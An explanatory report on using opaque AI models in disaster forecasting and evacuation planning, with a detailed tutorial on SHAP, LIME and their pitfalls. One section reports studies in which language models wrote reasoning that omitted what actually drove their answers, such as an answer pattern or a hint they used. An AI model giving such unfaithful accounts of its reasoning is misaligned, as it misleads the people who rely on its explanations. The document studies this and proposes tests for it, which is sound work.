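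Forecasts of a storm's strength allow a fairer comparison. SHIPS is a linear regression whose inputs include a physics-based model's summary of conditions around the storm. One day ahead in the Atlantic, its average error in wind speed was 11.1 knots, compared with 9.4 for DeepMind's model. Three days ahead, the errors were 23.0 and 14.6 knots. A forecaster might reasonably keep the regression for tomorrow's winds, but would lose a lot of accuracy by using it for an evacuation decision three days out.

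Few people could follow a physics-based model, so replacing one with a neural network sacrifices less understanding than it may seem to. Still, Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that the new models make forecasters uncomfortable because "we like to know *why* you're getting the right answer".

The 2025 Atlantic season was a hard test, with three Category 5 hurricanes and many storms that strengthened rapidly. One of the three, Melissa, struck Jamaica. NOAA, the Hurricane Center's parent agency, reports that DeepMind's track forecasts for it were as accurate as the official ones or slightly better.

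Figures for 2026 are still preliminary. DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were up to 30 per cent better than the official ones by early September, according to data compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, and reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October, Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that the European and US physics-based ensembles placed landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. DeepMind's forecast was closest to the actual location and, three days ahead, was within a few hours of the actual time. It predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the official forecast did.

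The center can check hundreds of forecasts in a season, but those forecasts cover far fewer storms. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

### Weather beyond the record

Neural networks learn from past weather, so they may predict unprecedented weather poorly. Zhang and colleagues (2026) seemed to confirm this when they found that three AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken, and by how much, as *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) recounts. However, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) notes that other studies found AI forecasts of extremes slightly better than physics-based ones, or more informative.

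Part of the conflict comes from what the models were trained to predict. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, 40°C, and therefore no record, even if it has learned the correct odds. An ensemble produces many possible outcomes and would put half of them at 42°C, giving an even chance of a record.

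Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two AI ensembles on temperatures over land in 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). For record heat three days ahead, DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, the better of the two, improved on the European physics-based ensemble's score by 24 per cent. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

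A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble achieved much of the same improvement. It improved the Brier score by 14 per cent and cut the share of records above every outcome in the ensemble to between 9 and 16 per cent, although the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. WeatherNext 2's Brier score is about 12 per cent better than that of the corrected ensemble (1 − 0.76/0.86). An agency that compares a new AI model with an uncorrected old one will overestimate the gain.

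Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year and found that they kept their advantage for temperatures well beyond the old heat and cold records. For wind, the advantage shrank as speeds exceeded the old record by more and as forecasts reached further ahead. The ensembles' grid squares, about 100 miles from north to south, are too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, so these results are weak evidence of how well AI predicts unprecedented hurricane winds.

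### River floods

An opaque model has predicted river flow better than one that an expert can follow. The Sacramento model, which hydrologists have used for decades, tracks water through a few named stores in the soil. In *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, Frederik Kratzert and colleagues (2019) compared it with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes the weather day by day and updates a set of numbers as it goes. They scored both on 531 US river basins with a measure equivalent to R². The LSTM had a median score of 0.69 on rivers whose records it had never used, compared with 0.64 for the Sacramento model, which was calibrated on each river's own records.

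That gap is modest, and a hydrologist with good local records might accept it to keep a model they can check. But many rivers that flood have no gauge, so nobody can calibrate the Sacramento model to them in this way. In *Global Prediction of Extreme Floods in Ungauged Watersheds*, Grey Nearing and colleagues (2024) used an LSTM to forecast floods on such rivers around the world. Its forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as a leading global system's same-day estimates, or more so.

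The data came from 5,680 gauges. Floods of a size expected once in five years are rare on any one river, but that many gauges should together record more than 1,100 of them a year. Researchers can therefore test the network on many floods, even though a particular town may have had only one or two to check its own forecast against.

Jonathan Frame and colleagues (2022) tested LSTMs on extreme floods after leaving such floods out of the training data. The networks were still relatively accurate compared with the Sacramento model and the US National Water Model. A version that had to conserve water was less accurate on extreme floods than the ordinary LSTM. Reviewers therefore have to test whether making a model obey a physical law improves its predictions, even though the constraint may reassure them.

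### Traffic in the Kincade Fire

Xiaojian Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a neural network to predict trips during the 2019 Kincade Fire in Sonoma County, California, from mobile-device location records. The network links areas so that conditions in one can affect the prediction for the next, and the researchers updated it as new data arrived. It predicted better than all the models they compared it with.

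Location data can show within hours whether such a forecast was right, which helps operators notice when it starts to fail. But all the data come from one fire, so they are weak evidence of how the network would perform in a faster fire or on a different road network. The model's most important inputs were evacuation orders and warnings, distance from the fire, and changes in population. Planners can understand all of these, so a county should test a short formula that uses them before it buys the network. The case for an opaque model is weaker here than for hurricane tracks, where the simple alternative has performed poorly for years.

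### Testing a model that nobody can follow

London's argument for tested accuracy applies best to forecasts that agencies can check often. But a track record covers only one version of a model, and Meszaros reports that developers update AI forecasts within months or even weeks. Before relying on a new version, an agency should test it on past events that occurred after its training data ended. For example, Van Velthoven and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 on 2022 using a version trained only on data through 2021.

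If the forecast is a probability, the agency should check that it is calibrated, meaning that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. Suppose a flood model gave a 30 per cent chance of water over a levee on 200 occasions, and water came over on 62 of them (31 per cent). It gave an 80 per cent chance on another 50, and water came over on 28 (56 per cent). Planners can use the model's 30 per cent as it is, but should treat its 80 per cent as about 56 per cent. Ten occasions would be far too few for this check, because even if 30 per cent were exactly right, water could easily come over anywhere from one to five times.

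Good calibration on ordinary days does not guarantee it for extremes. In Wessel and colleagues' test, temperatures in the top tenth of the historical range occurred 14 per cent more often than the physics-based ensemble had predicted, but records occurred 48 per cent more often. WeatherNext 2 predicted both frequencies almost correctly.

Forecasters who run a physics-based model alongside the neural network can see when the two disagree, but not which one is right. A forecaster who trusted the physics-based model before Isaias would have been wrong. The Hurricane Center usually blends several models, and in 2025 one blend had an average five-day error of 162.4 nautical miles in the Atlantic, smaller than that of DeepMind's model or the official forecast.

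Tests can also identify uses that an agency should forbid. The European forecasting centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks well in 2025, but it predicted their strength less accurately than a simple climatological average. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut this error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. Local 10 explains that the correction applies only to the model's single forecast, so forecasters should still distrust the winds in its ensemble.

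### An opaque forecast and a readable rule

An agency can limit an opaque model further by letting it predict only the hazard and leaving the decision to a rule that anyone can read. Consider a nursing home beside a river, with invented numbers. Moving frail people is dangerous, as the evacuation for Hurricane Rita showed. Suppose that a move causes 0.3 deaths on average, and that a flood with the residents still inside causes 3. If p is the probability that water will enter the building, staying causes an expected 3p deaths, so moving is safer when

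3p > 0.3, or p > 0.1

The home therefore moves its residents if the chance of water entering within 48 hours is above 10 per cent.

A neural network now produces 50 possible river levels, and nine of them (18 per cent) would put water in the building. When past forecasts gave a probability of about 18 per cent, the river reached the predicted level only 12 per cent of the time. The home uses the corrected figure, 12 per cent, and moves its residents. Staff should know beforehand that about seven in eight moves at this probability will prove unnecessary.

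Relatives and doctors can question every number in the rule without knowing how the forecast works. If a doctor shows that moving these residents would cause 0.6 deaths on average, the threshold rises to 20 per cent and they stay. After a flood, an inquiry can examine the forecast's calibration and the choice of threshold separately.

With a threshold, a small change in the forecast can also reverse the decision. DeepMind's predictions for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, jumped around before settling on the right track, while the official forecast shifted gradually. The home could wait for two consecutive forecasts above 10 per cent, but forecasts come every six hours, so waiting would use up six of its 48 hours.

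The rule does not improve the forecast it relies on. If the network's training data contained no dam failures, nobody can learn that from reading the rule. The design also suits forecasting hazards better than ranking people for rescue, because in a ranking the prediction of who needs help largely determines where the boats go.

### Concepts inside image models

Analysts can partly determine what an image model has learned. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) examines two neural networks that find floodwater and cars in drone photographs of a flood.

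Their method takes a prediction, such as a box drawn around a car, and works backwards through the network, dividing the prediction's score among the internal units that contributed to it. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, but this method divides it among groups of units, each of which responds to a visual pattern, or concept. People identify a concept by looking at the training images in which it matters most. The method then groups training predictions that relied on similar concepts and compares each new prediction with the nearest group.

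The car detector had four such groups: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and assorted blurry cars. The blurry group made up 11 per cent of the training examples, and software could warn a user whenever a new detection falls into it. In one photograph, the network mistook a roof window for a white car. The method flagged this prediction as an outlier because it relied unusually heavily on a concept that the researchers identified as the side windows of white vehicles. Checking each pixel's range would probably have missed this, because the individual colours were not unusual.

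Heydari and colleagues do not report how often the flags catch mistakes or interrupt correct detections, which a rescue team would need to know. The detector also has a low F1 score for cars, 0.571. F1 combines the share of real cars that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are real. If the two shares were equal, the detector would miss 43 per cent of cars. The method explains only detections, so a car that the detector misses produces no explanation or warning.

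### Language models that write out their reasoning

A large language model is opaque, even though it writes its answers in ordinary sentences. FLARE, the system described in *From Perceptions to Decisions*, uses one to predict whether a household will evacuate in a wildfire. A regression first picks the survey answers most closely related to people's sense of threat and risk. A random forest chooses one of four reasoning patterns. The language model then writes an assessment of how the household saw the danger, scores it from 1 to 5, and makes a prediction using notes on similar cases that it got wrong in training.

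On combined surveys from three fires, the best version of FLARE predicted correctly for 89.5 per cent of households, compared with 73.5 per cent for a random forest and 69.7 per cent for logistic regression. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 76 households, with 68 correct predictions from FLARE and 53 from logistic regression. Tests on a fire excluded entirely from training are more informative. The hybrid choice model in the table is a statistical model based on a theory of how people respond to danger.

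| Model | Kincade Fire: accuracy | Kincade Fire: stayers identified | Marshall Fire: accuracy | Marshall Fire: stayers identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 0.765 | 0.867 | 0.870 | 0.923 |
| Hybrid choice model | 0.678 | 0.736 | 0.593 | 0.124 |
| Logistic regression | 0.650 | 0.190 | 0.620 | 0.650 |
| Random forest | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.540 | 0.000 |

The random forest had the highest accuracy on the Kincade Fire because it predicted that everyone would leave. FLARE was much better at finding the people who stayed, which is what a county would want. However, people answered the surveys after the fires, and their answers include how much danger they had felt, which a county can't look up in advance. The language model's training text may also have included accounts of both fires.

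FLARE also gives a written reason for each prediction, but that reason may not be what produced the prediction. The random forest learns to choose the reasoning pattern most likely to give the right prediction, whether or not the household reasoned that way. In a version built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, removing the structured reasoning lowered accuracy only from 0.816 to 0.773, so the model could make most of its correct predictions without that reasoning.

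A language model computes its answer using a very large set of internal numbers. Its written reasoning can influence the answer, because the words it has already written affect what comes next, but the reasoning need not mention everything else that influenced the answer. *From Perceptions to Decisions* itself warns that such reasoning can mislead, and cites experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern.

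Later models trained to reason at length had the same problem. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so a county should test the one it is offered.

Such a test needs no access to the model's internal workings. Suppose FLARE predicts that a household will stay and gives the lack of an evacuation order as the reason. An analyst can add an order, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the model several times. If it still predicts that the household will stay, the missing order probably did not determine the prediction. The analyst should also change facts missing from the explanation, such as income or race. If the prediction then changes, the explanation left out something that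 mattered.

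## Explaining an opaque model's predictions with SHAP

An analyst who changes one input and reruns a model, as in the test of FLARE's explanations, learns how much that input matters when the others stay the same. But if two inputs interact, the credit each one gets depends on which the analyst changes first. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) averages each input's credit over every possible order.

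### Dividing a 60-point rise between two inputs

In an invented example, an opaque model predicts that 10 per cent of households will leave an inland zone if there is no evacuation order and 30 per cent if there is one. For a coastal zone, it predicts 20 per cent without an order and 70 per cent with one. The planner wants to know how much of the rise from 10 to 70 per cent to attribute to the order and how much to the location.

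| Sequence | Points added by the order | Points added by the location |
|---|---|---|
| Order first, then location | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 40 (from 30 to 70) |
| Location first, then order | 50 (from 20 to 70) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The averages are the Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model with d inputs, the share of input i is

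φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction when i is added to S. The first bracket weights that change by the proportion of all d! orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways, and the inputs after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways. With two inputs, the weight is always 1/2. With three, it is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/3 when i comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two inputs that could come before i when i is second.

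Shapley proved that only his rule has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the whole rise in the prediction. Inputs that always add the same amount get the same share. An input that never changes the prediction gets a share of zero. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two models.

The example shows why only one answer satisfies these properties. Of the 60 points, an order adds 20 on its own, a coastal location adds 10 on its own, and the two together add another 30. Each of these pieces can be treated as a separate model. Location has no effect in the first, so the order gets all 20 points. The order has no effect in the second, so location gets all 10. Both inputs matter equally in the third, so each gets 15. The totals are 35 for the order and 25 for location. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*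 (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the same argument for any number of inputs.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) combined Shapley's rule and several existing explanation methods in a common framework and named the result SHAP. They identified the rule by a slightly different set of three properties. Local accuracy means that the shares and the starting value add up to the prediction, and missingness means that an absent input gets no share. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every group, its share must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) formally proves that only the Shapley values satisfy all three.

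The proof doesn't make the rule right for every purpose. Splitting the joint 30 points equally between the order and the coast is fair if they are players in a game, but a county controls only the order. If the county withdrew the order from the coastal zone, the model's prediction would fall from 70 to 20 per cent, a drop of 50 points, although SHAP attributes only 35 points to the order. A planner who wants to know what the model predicts without the order should run the model with the order removed.

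### What the model uses when an input is absent

Most models can't make a prediction with an input left blank, so calculating v(S) requires substitute values for the missing inputs. In the example, removing the order meant assuming there was none, and removing the location meant moving the zone inland. An inland zone with no order therefore served as the background data, the reference cases against which SHAP measures what an input adds. A different background changes the shares, even though the model and its 70 per cent prediction stay the same.

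| Background zones | Starting prediction | Order's share | Location's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland, no order | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Inland, under an order | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Coastal, no order | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 80% inland with no order, 20% coastal under an order | 22 | 28 | 20 |

In the bottom row, SHAP compares the zone with each background zone and averages the results. The order gets 35 points in four-fifths of the comparisons and 0 in the rest, where the two zones are identical, so its share is 28 points.

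All four rows are correct answers to different questions. A planner who asks why this zone is predicted to empty when most of the county is not needs the whole county as background. A planner who asks why it is predicted to empty faster than other zones under the same order needs only those other zones as background, and the order then gets no credit. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes such shares also report the assumptions behind them. The choice of background is probably the assumption a planner most needs to know.

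There is also a choice in how to use the background. The table fills each gap with values from the background cases:

v(S) = average of f(known inputs from this case, the rest from a background case)

Every coastal zone in the mixed background is under an order and no inland zone is. Filling the gaps therefore means asking the model about inland zones under an order, which this county doesn't have. The alternative is to average only over cases that match what is known:

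v(S) = average of f over the cases whose inputs in S equal this case's

Knowing that a zone is under an order now implies it is on the coast, so either fact alone raises the prediction from 22 to 70. Each input therefore gets 24 points, whereas filling the gaps gave them 28 and 20. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, which is rare in emergency data.

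### Computing the shares

The exact formula uses v(S) for every possible group of inputs. The 13 inputs of the Katrina and Rita survey form 8,192 groups, few enough for a computer to evaluate, but 40 inputs would form about 1.1 trillion.

One solution is to sample. The software picks a random sequence of inputs and a random background case, then follows the sequence, changing the background case's inputs one at a time to match the case it is explaining. It records the change in the prediction at each step and averages these changes over many sequences. In the two-input example with an inland background, the order adds 20 or 50 points with equal probability, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 15 points. A hundred random sequences would estimate the order's share with a standard error of 1.5 points, and halving that error would take 400 sequences.

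Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually gets similar precision from fewer predictions. It tries a selection of groups and fits a linear formula to the model's output:

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Each z is 1 if the input is present and 0 if it is absent. The formula has to match both the starting prediction and the final one. For the groups in between, the fit gives a group of k inputs the weight

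(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of groups of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the fitted φ's equal to the Shapley values when the fit includes every group.

The example is small enough to check by hand. The formula must start at 10 and reach 70, so if the order's share is φ, the location's is 60 − φ. The model adds 20 points for the order alone and 10 for the location alone. The best fit therefore minimises

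(20 − φ)² + (10 − (60 − φ))² = (20 − φ)² + (φ − 50)²

which is smallest halfway between 20 and 50, at φ = 35.

Both methods need only the ability to query the model, so a county could use them on a vendor's secret system. For tree ensembles there is something better. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, present an exact method, now usually called TreeSHAP. It passes down each tree and works out for many groups at once how they would reach each endpoint, so it never has to run the groups one by one. An ensemble's output is a sum over its trees, so the method can add up the shares from each tree. The work grows in proportion to

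number of trees × endpoints per tree × depth²

Tree SHAP's running time grows with the number of trees, times the endpoints per tree, times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 endpoints each and a depth of five, that product is 400,000, regardless of the number of inputs. For one of their medical datasets, with 333 inputs, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that computing ordinary SHAP values by sampling would take almost two days of processor time.

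An earlier, simpler method followed a case down the tree and credited each input with the change in the average prediction at its question. This method fails because it uses only a single sequence, so two trees that make identical predictions can give the same input different credit. In the example, a tree that asked about the order first would credit the order with 20 points, while a tree that asked about location first would credit the order with 50.

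TreeSHAP has two ways of handling an absent input. At a split on an absent input, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights each by the number of training cases that took it. If 1,000 training households reached a split on whether they were under an order, and 200 of them were, the "yes" branch gets a weight of 0.2. This roughly corresponds to averaging over matching cases and needs no separate background data, but the analyst can't choose the comparison group. The interventional version fills in absent inputs with values from background cases that the analyst selects. A SHAP chart from a tree ensemble is therefore hard to interpret unless its caption identifies the version used.

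None of this calculation is necessary with a transparent model. As Lundberg and Lee write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". If an analyst fills the gaps from the background, an input's share in a logistic regression, measured in log-odds, is its weight multiplied by its value minus the background average. In the invented formula used earlier, an order adds 1.5. If 40 per cent of background households are under an order, a household under one gets a share of 1.5 × 0.6 = +0.9, and a household without one gets −0.6. An official could work out these shares from the printed weights.

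### What the charts can tell a planner

A single prediction is often shown as a force plot or waterfall chart, which starts at the average prediction for the background and adds a bar for each input until it reaches the model's prediction for that case. With the mixed background above, the chart would start at 22 per cent, add 28 points for the order and 20 for the location, and end at 70. A duty officer could use it to catch bad data. If a zone has been under an order since noon but the chart shows the order input lowering the prediction, the update probably never reached the model.

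Software for yes-or-no models often reports contributions to the log-odds, so the bars may not be in percentage points. The shares in the example hardly change on the log-odds scale, where the order gets 59 per cent of the total instead of 58. But the joint effect of order and location shrinks from half the total rise to 29 per cent, so how strongly two inputs appear to work together depends partly on the units.

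Summary charts combine the explanations of many cases. The simplest is a bar chart of each input's average share, ignoring plus and minus signs. It can hide inputs that matter a lot in only a few places. Suppose that having a large nursing home adds 30 points to the predicted need for rescue in 20 census tracts out of 1,000 and almost nothing elsewhere, while average income moves every tract's prediction by two points. The nursing home's average is about 0.6 and income's is 2, so income's bar is more than three times as long. Lundberg and colleagues prefer a chart that draws a dot for every case, on which the 20 tracts would stand out as a long tail.

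A dependence plot shows one input's value on the horizontal axis and its share on the vertical axis. For a GAM with no two-input terms, the dots would trace the model's own curve. For a tree ensemble they usually scatter, because the same value can affect the prediction more in some cases than in others. In one medical model that Lundberg and colleagues examined, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk of death more for younger people than for older ones.

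SHAP interaction values separate these joint effects from the effect of each input alone. In the two-input example, the order gets 20 points and the location gets 10. The other 30 are their joint effect, and the method records half under each input. This shows a planner that the model predicts orders will work much better on the coast, which the plain shares of 35 and 25 don't show. But every pair of inputs gets its own value, so someone has to decide which pairs to look at.

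Once the outcome of a case is known, SHAP can also explain the model's error by dividing it among the inputs. Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, deliberately swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The model's overall error did not reveal the mistake, but a chart of the error attributed to one of those rooms showed when it began. The same technique could find a faulty river gauge or traffic sensor, because river and traffic forecasts can soon be checked against what happened. It would be of little use for an evacuation model that can be checked against only one storm every few years.

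### LIME and partial dependence plots

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also explains a single prediction by fitting a simple formula to an opaque model. It generates variations on the case, records the model's predictions for them, and gives more weight to variations that resemble the original. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) uses LIME alongside SHAP to explain models of power-system faults and building energy use, and limits LIME's explanations to a few of the most influential inputs.

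LIME differs from Kernel SHAP in its weights. Suppose LIME gives the coastal zone under an order a weight of 1 and halves the weight for each input it changes. The best-fitting formula then assigns 40 percentage points to the order and 30 to the location. Its baseline is −3.3 per cent, which is impossible, and its total is 66.7 per cent, while the model predicts 70. Other weights would give different shares. LIME's formula reasonably describes how the model behaves near one case, but its total doesn't have to equal the model's prediction.

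Partial dependence plots describe the whole model. The analyst sets one input to the same value in every case, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. In the mixed background, the average prediction is 12 per cent with the order removed everywhere and 38 per cent with it imposed everywhere. Unlike SHAP, this shows a planner what the model predicts on average if everyone gets an order. But the 26-point rise is an average that hides the difference between a 20-point rise inland and a 50-point rise on the coast.

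*Fairness and Explainability of Random Forest Regression* uses SHAP plots to examine predictions of rescue requests during Hurricane Harvey. It reports that a random forest predicted more requests where environmental vulnerability was higher, fewer people had digital devices and fewer homes were rented. The device finding is surprising, since people without a phone or computer can hardly post a request. Perhaps those areas flooded worse, or neighbours and relatives posted for residents without devices, but the plot shows only the pattern the model learned, not its cause.

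### Wildfire forecasts and Evac-Cast

Most disaster studies use SHAP to show which inputs a trained model relies on. Vu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Insight*, applied it to several wildfire models to find the main inputs and possible biases. *XGBoost meets INLA* (2025) charts the ten most influential inputs for predicting the number of fires and the area burnt in Portugal. High temperatures raised many forecasts, as fire experts would expect, though the paper describes such relationships as non-causal. The SHAP values cover only the XGBoost stage, which makes the central forecast. A second statistical model supplies most of the uncertainty, so a fire chief can't use the chart to see why one forecast is less certain than another.

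*Evac-Cast* (2025) uses XGBoost to predict the share of people who will leave each census tract, a problem closer to the one a county faces. Its data come from two hurricanes and two wildfires, and its inputs describe hazard strength, community vulnerability, readiness to evacuate and the built environment. The average error was 4.5 percentage points for hurricanes and 3.5 for wildfires. According to SHAP, hazard strength contributed most to the predictions for both.

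In a zone of 4,000 households, an error of 4.5 percentage points is 180 households, which would be accurate enough for most traffic plans. But if the tracts' evacuation rates were typically within five points of the average, predicting the average everywhere would have done nearly as well. With data from only two hurricanes, the model can also be tested on an unseen storm only twice, and a random split of tracts would be a weaker test.

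*Evac-Cast* concludes that agencies could forecast evacuations without surveying people about their fears and intentions, because the model did well without such inputs. The model's prediction errors give this conclusion some support, but the SHAP ranking gives it none, because SHAP can only attribute predictions to inputs the model has. SHAP ranks hazard strength highest, which is reassuring but of little use to a planner, who already expects more people to flee a stronger storm. Before landfall, the county would have to enter forecast winds and surge, and errors in those forecasts would add to the model's own. No agency appears to have used *Evac-Cast* to plan an evacuation.

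### Flood recovery in Beijing

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) focus on the choice of background in *Local Spatial TreeSHAP*. They studied 779 communities in two Beijing districts after the extreme rainstorm of July 2023. The outcome was a score for how resilient residents felt their community was, and the nine inputs described rainfall, rivers, land, roads, services and population.

Zhao and colleagues fitted a separate random forest for each community, using its 50 nearest neighbours and giving closer ones more weight. On communities left out of training, these local forests achieved an R² of 0.741, compared with about 0.30 for a single forest covering the whole area.

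Ordinary TreeSHAP would explain each local forest against a broader background that ignores those distance weights. A mountain village would then get large negative shares merely because it isn't a city suburb. The new method uses the same weights for the explanation as for the forest. If b is the distance at which a neighbour stops counting, a neighbour at distance d gets the weight

[1 − (d/b)²]²

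so one halfway out counts for 0.56 and one nine-tenths of the way out for 0.04. The starting value becomes the weighted average prediction for nearby communities, and the shares still add up exactly.

For one mountain village, which the study calls Community S, the forest model predicted a score of 17.42, against a local starting value of 18.55. In the chart for that prediction, the rainfall of 700 millimetres had the largest effect. Land-cover diversity came first in another chart, which ranked the inputs by local importance. The two charts do not conflict, because the first explains a single score and the second summarises the inputs' influence, but a planner could easily think they do.

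The difference that SHAP explains here is only 1.13 points, and for a half-urban community in the foothills it is 0.77. SHAP explains each prediction exactly, but both differences are smaller than the forests' average error of 1.66 points.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the SHAP values were on average 66 per cent less clustered on the map than the inputs, and take this as evidence that what makes a community resilient varies from place to place. Part of the drop comes from the method, because measuring each community against its neighbours removes the broad regional pattern from the SHAP values even if every input has the same effect everywhere.

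In dense areas, Zhao and colleagues recommend coordinating existing services better and putting emergency facilities inside new commercial developments. In half-urban areas, they would make permits for more paving depend on new drainage and emergency roads. They would designate mountain settlements at risk of more than 600 millimetres of rain as special evacuation planning areas, and any with fewer than two independent roads would have to get another. They would also ban new permanent homes where roads run alongside rivers, because a flood there cuts off rescuers.

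A second road out of a mountain village is a sensible precaution whatever the model predicts, but the 600-millimetre threshold is harder to defend. It comes from a bend in a chart of one model's behaviour after one storm, and in the charts for Community S the bend falls anywhere between 500 and 600. The model also predicts how resilient residents felt, which may not match whether they could get out. To check the results, the team interviewed ten officials and managers and two residents, who could explain many of the patterns from experience. Their explanations lend the results some support, but people who know a place well could probably explain a different ranking too.

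Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method in only one case, using a snapshot taken 30 days after the storm. They do not report that any agency has adopted the recommendations.

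## Testing whether SHAP explanations can be relied on

A SHAP chart can make sense to local officials, as the charts did in Beijing, and still describe the model incorrectly. Critics of SHAP have found several ways this can happen, and a county can test for most of them with ordinary software.

### Two inputs that carry the same information

Suppose an opaque model uses only distance to the coast to predict the share of households that will leave each zone. It predicts 70 per cent for coastal zones and 20 per cent for inland ones. Half the county's zones are coastal and half are inland, so the average prediction is 45 per cent. The data also include elevation, which the model does not use. Every coastal zone is low and every inland zone is high, so elevation duplicates distance exactly. The prediction for a coastal zone is 25 points above the average, and SHAP must divide the credit for those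 points between the two features.

Whether SHAP explanations can be relied on depends on how the software treats an absent input. Marginal (or interventional) SHAP fills the gap with values from the background cases, while conditional SHAP averages only over cases that match on the inputs that are present.

| Inputs known | Marginal SHAP: average prediction | Conditional SHAP: average prediction |
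|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 45 |
| Distance | 70 | 70 |
| Elevation | 45 | 70 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |
| **Credit to distance** | **25** | **12.5** |
| **Credit to elevation** | **0** | **12.5** |

In the conditional version, whichever input comes first adds 25 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 12.5.

Marginal SHAP shows which inputs the model uses in its calculation, while conditional SHAP measures how much learning an input would tell someone about the model's prediction. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) work through a very similar example and argue that only the marginal version describes the model, because changing the elevation never changes the model's output.

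*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) demonstrates the problem with real data. A linear model trained on 442 diabetes patients used only three of the ten available inputs, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi also point out that exact matching fails for finely measured inputs. If no two zones have the same elevation or the same distance from the coast, either value identifies a single zone, and both inputs get equal credit whatever the model does. The software then has to count near values as matches, and each input's share of the credit depends on how near those values must be.

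Marginal SHAP has a different weakness. To fill in a missing elevation, it may use the model's prediction for a beachfront zone as high as an inland hill. This does no harm if the model ignores elevation, but if the model uses both elevation and closeness to the shore, its prediction for a kind of place absent from its training data would be unreliable and would affect the shares. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional SHAP, argues that the marginal version misleads for this reason when inputs depend strongly on each other. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, so the choice between the two versions is still disputed.

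Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22" and show that duplicating one input can change the credit given to an unrelated input. In the previous section's example, an evacuation order got 35 points and coastal location got 25. If an analyst adds a second column that repeats the location, and conditional SHAP starts from the same four predictions, the order gets 40 points and the two location columns get 10 each. The predictions haven't changed, but the order now looks four times as important as either location column.

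Marginal SHAP is usually better for finding faults in a model, because it gives no credit to a column that the model never uses. Conditional SHAP can reveal whether predictions follow race or income through other inputs, though comparing average predictions for different groups is a simpler way to check. When two inputs are near-duplicates, it is safest to treat them as one. Distance and elevation then get 25 points together in either version, and the order goes back to 35.

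### Cars and the causes of evacuation

A large SHAP share for car ownership, like a large weight in a formula, does not show that lending cars would get more people to evacuate. Janzing and colleagues call a model's inputs causes, but only of the model's output.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 households with a car left in the last hurricane, and 50 of every 100 without one. Changing the car input from "no" to "yes" raises the model's prediction from 50 to 80 per cent. But of the 50 carless households that stayed, perhaps only ten stayed just because they had no transport. The other 40 were caring for a relative, couldn't miss work or couldn't afford a motel. Lending cars to all of them would raise the share of carless households leaving to 60 per cent. SHAP would have described the model correctly, but a planner who expected 80 per cent to leave would be wrong by 20 percentage points.

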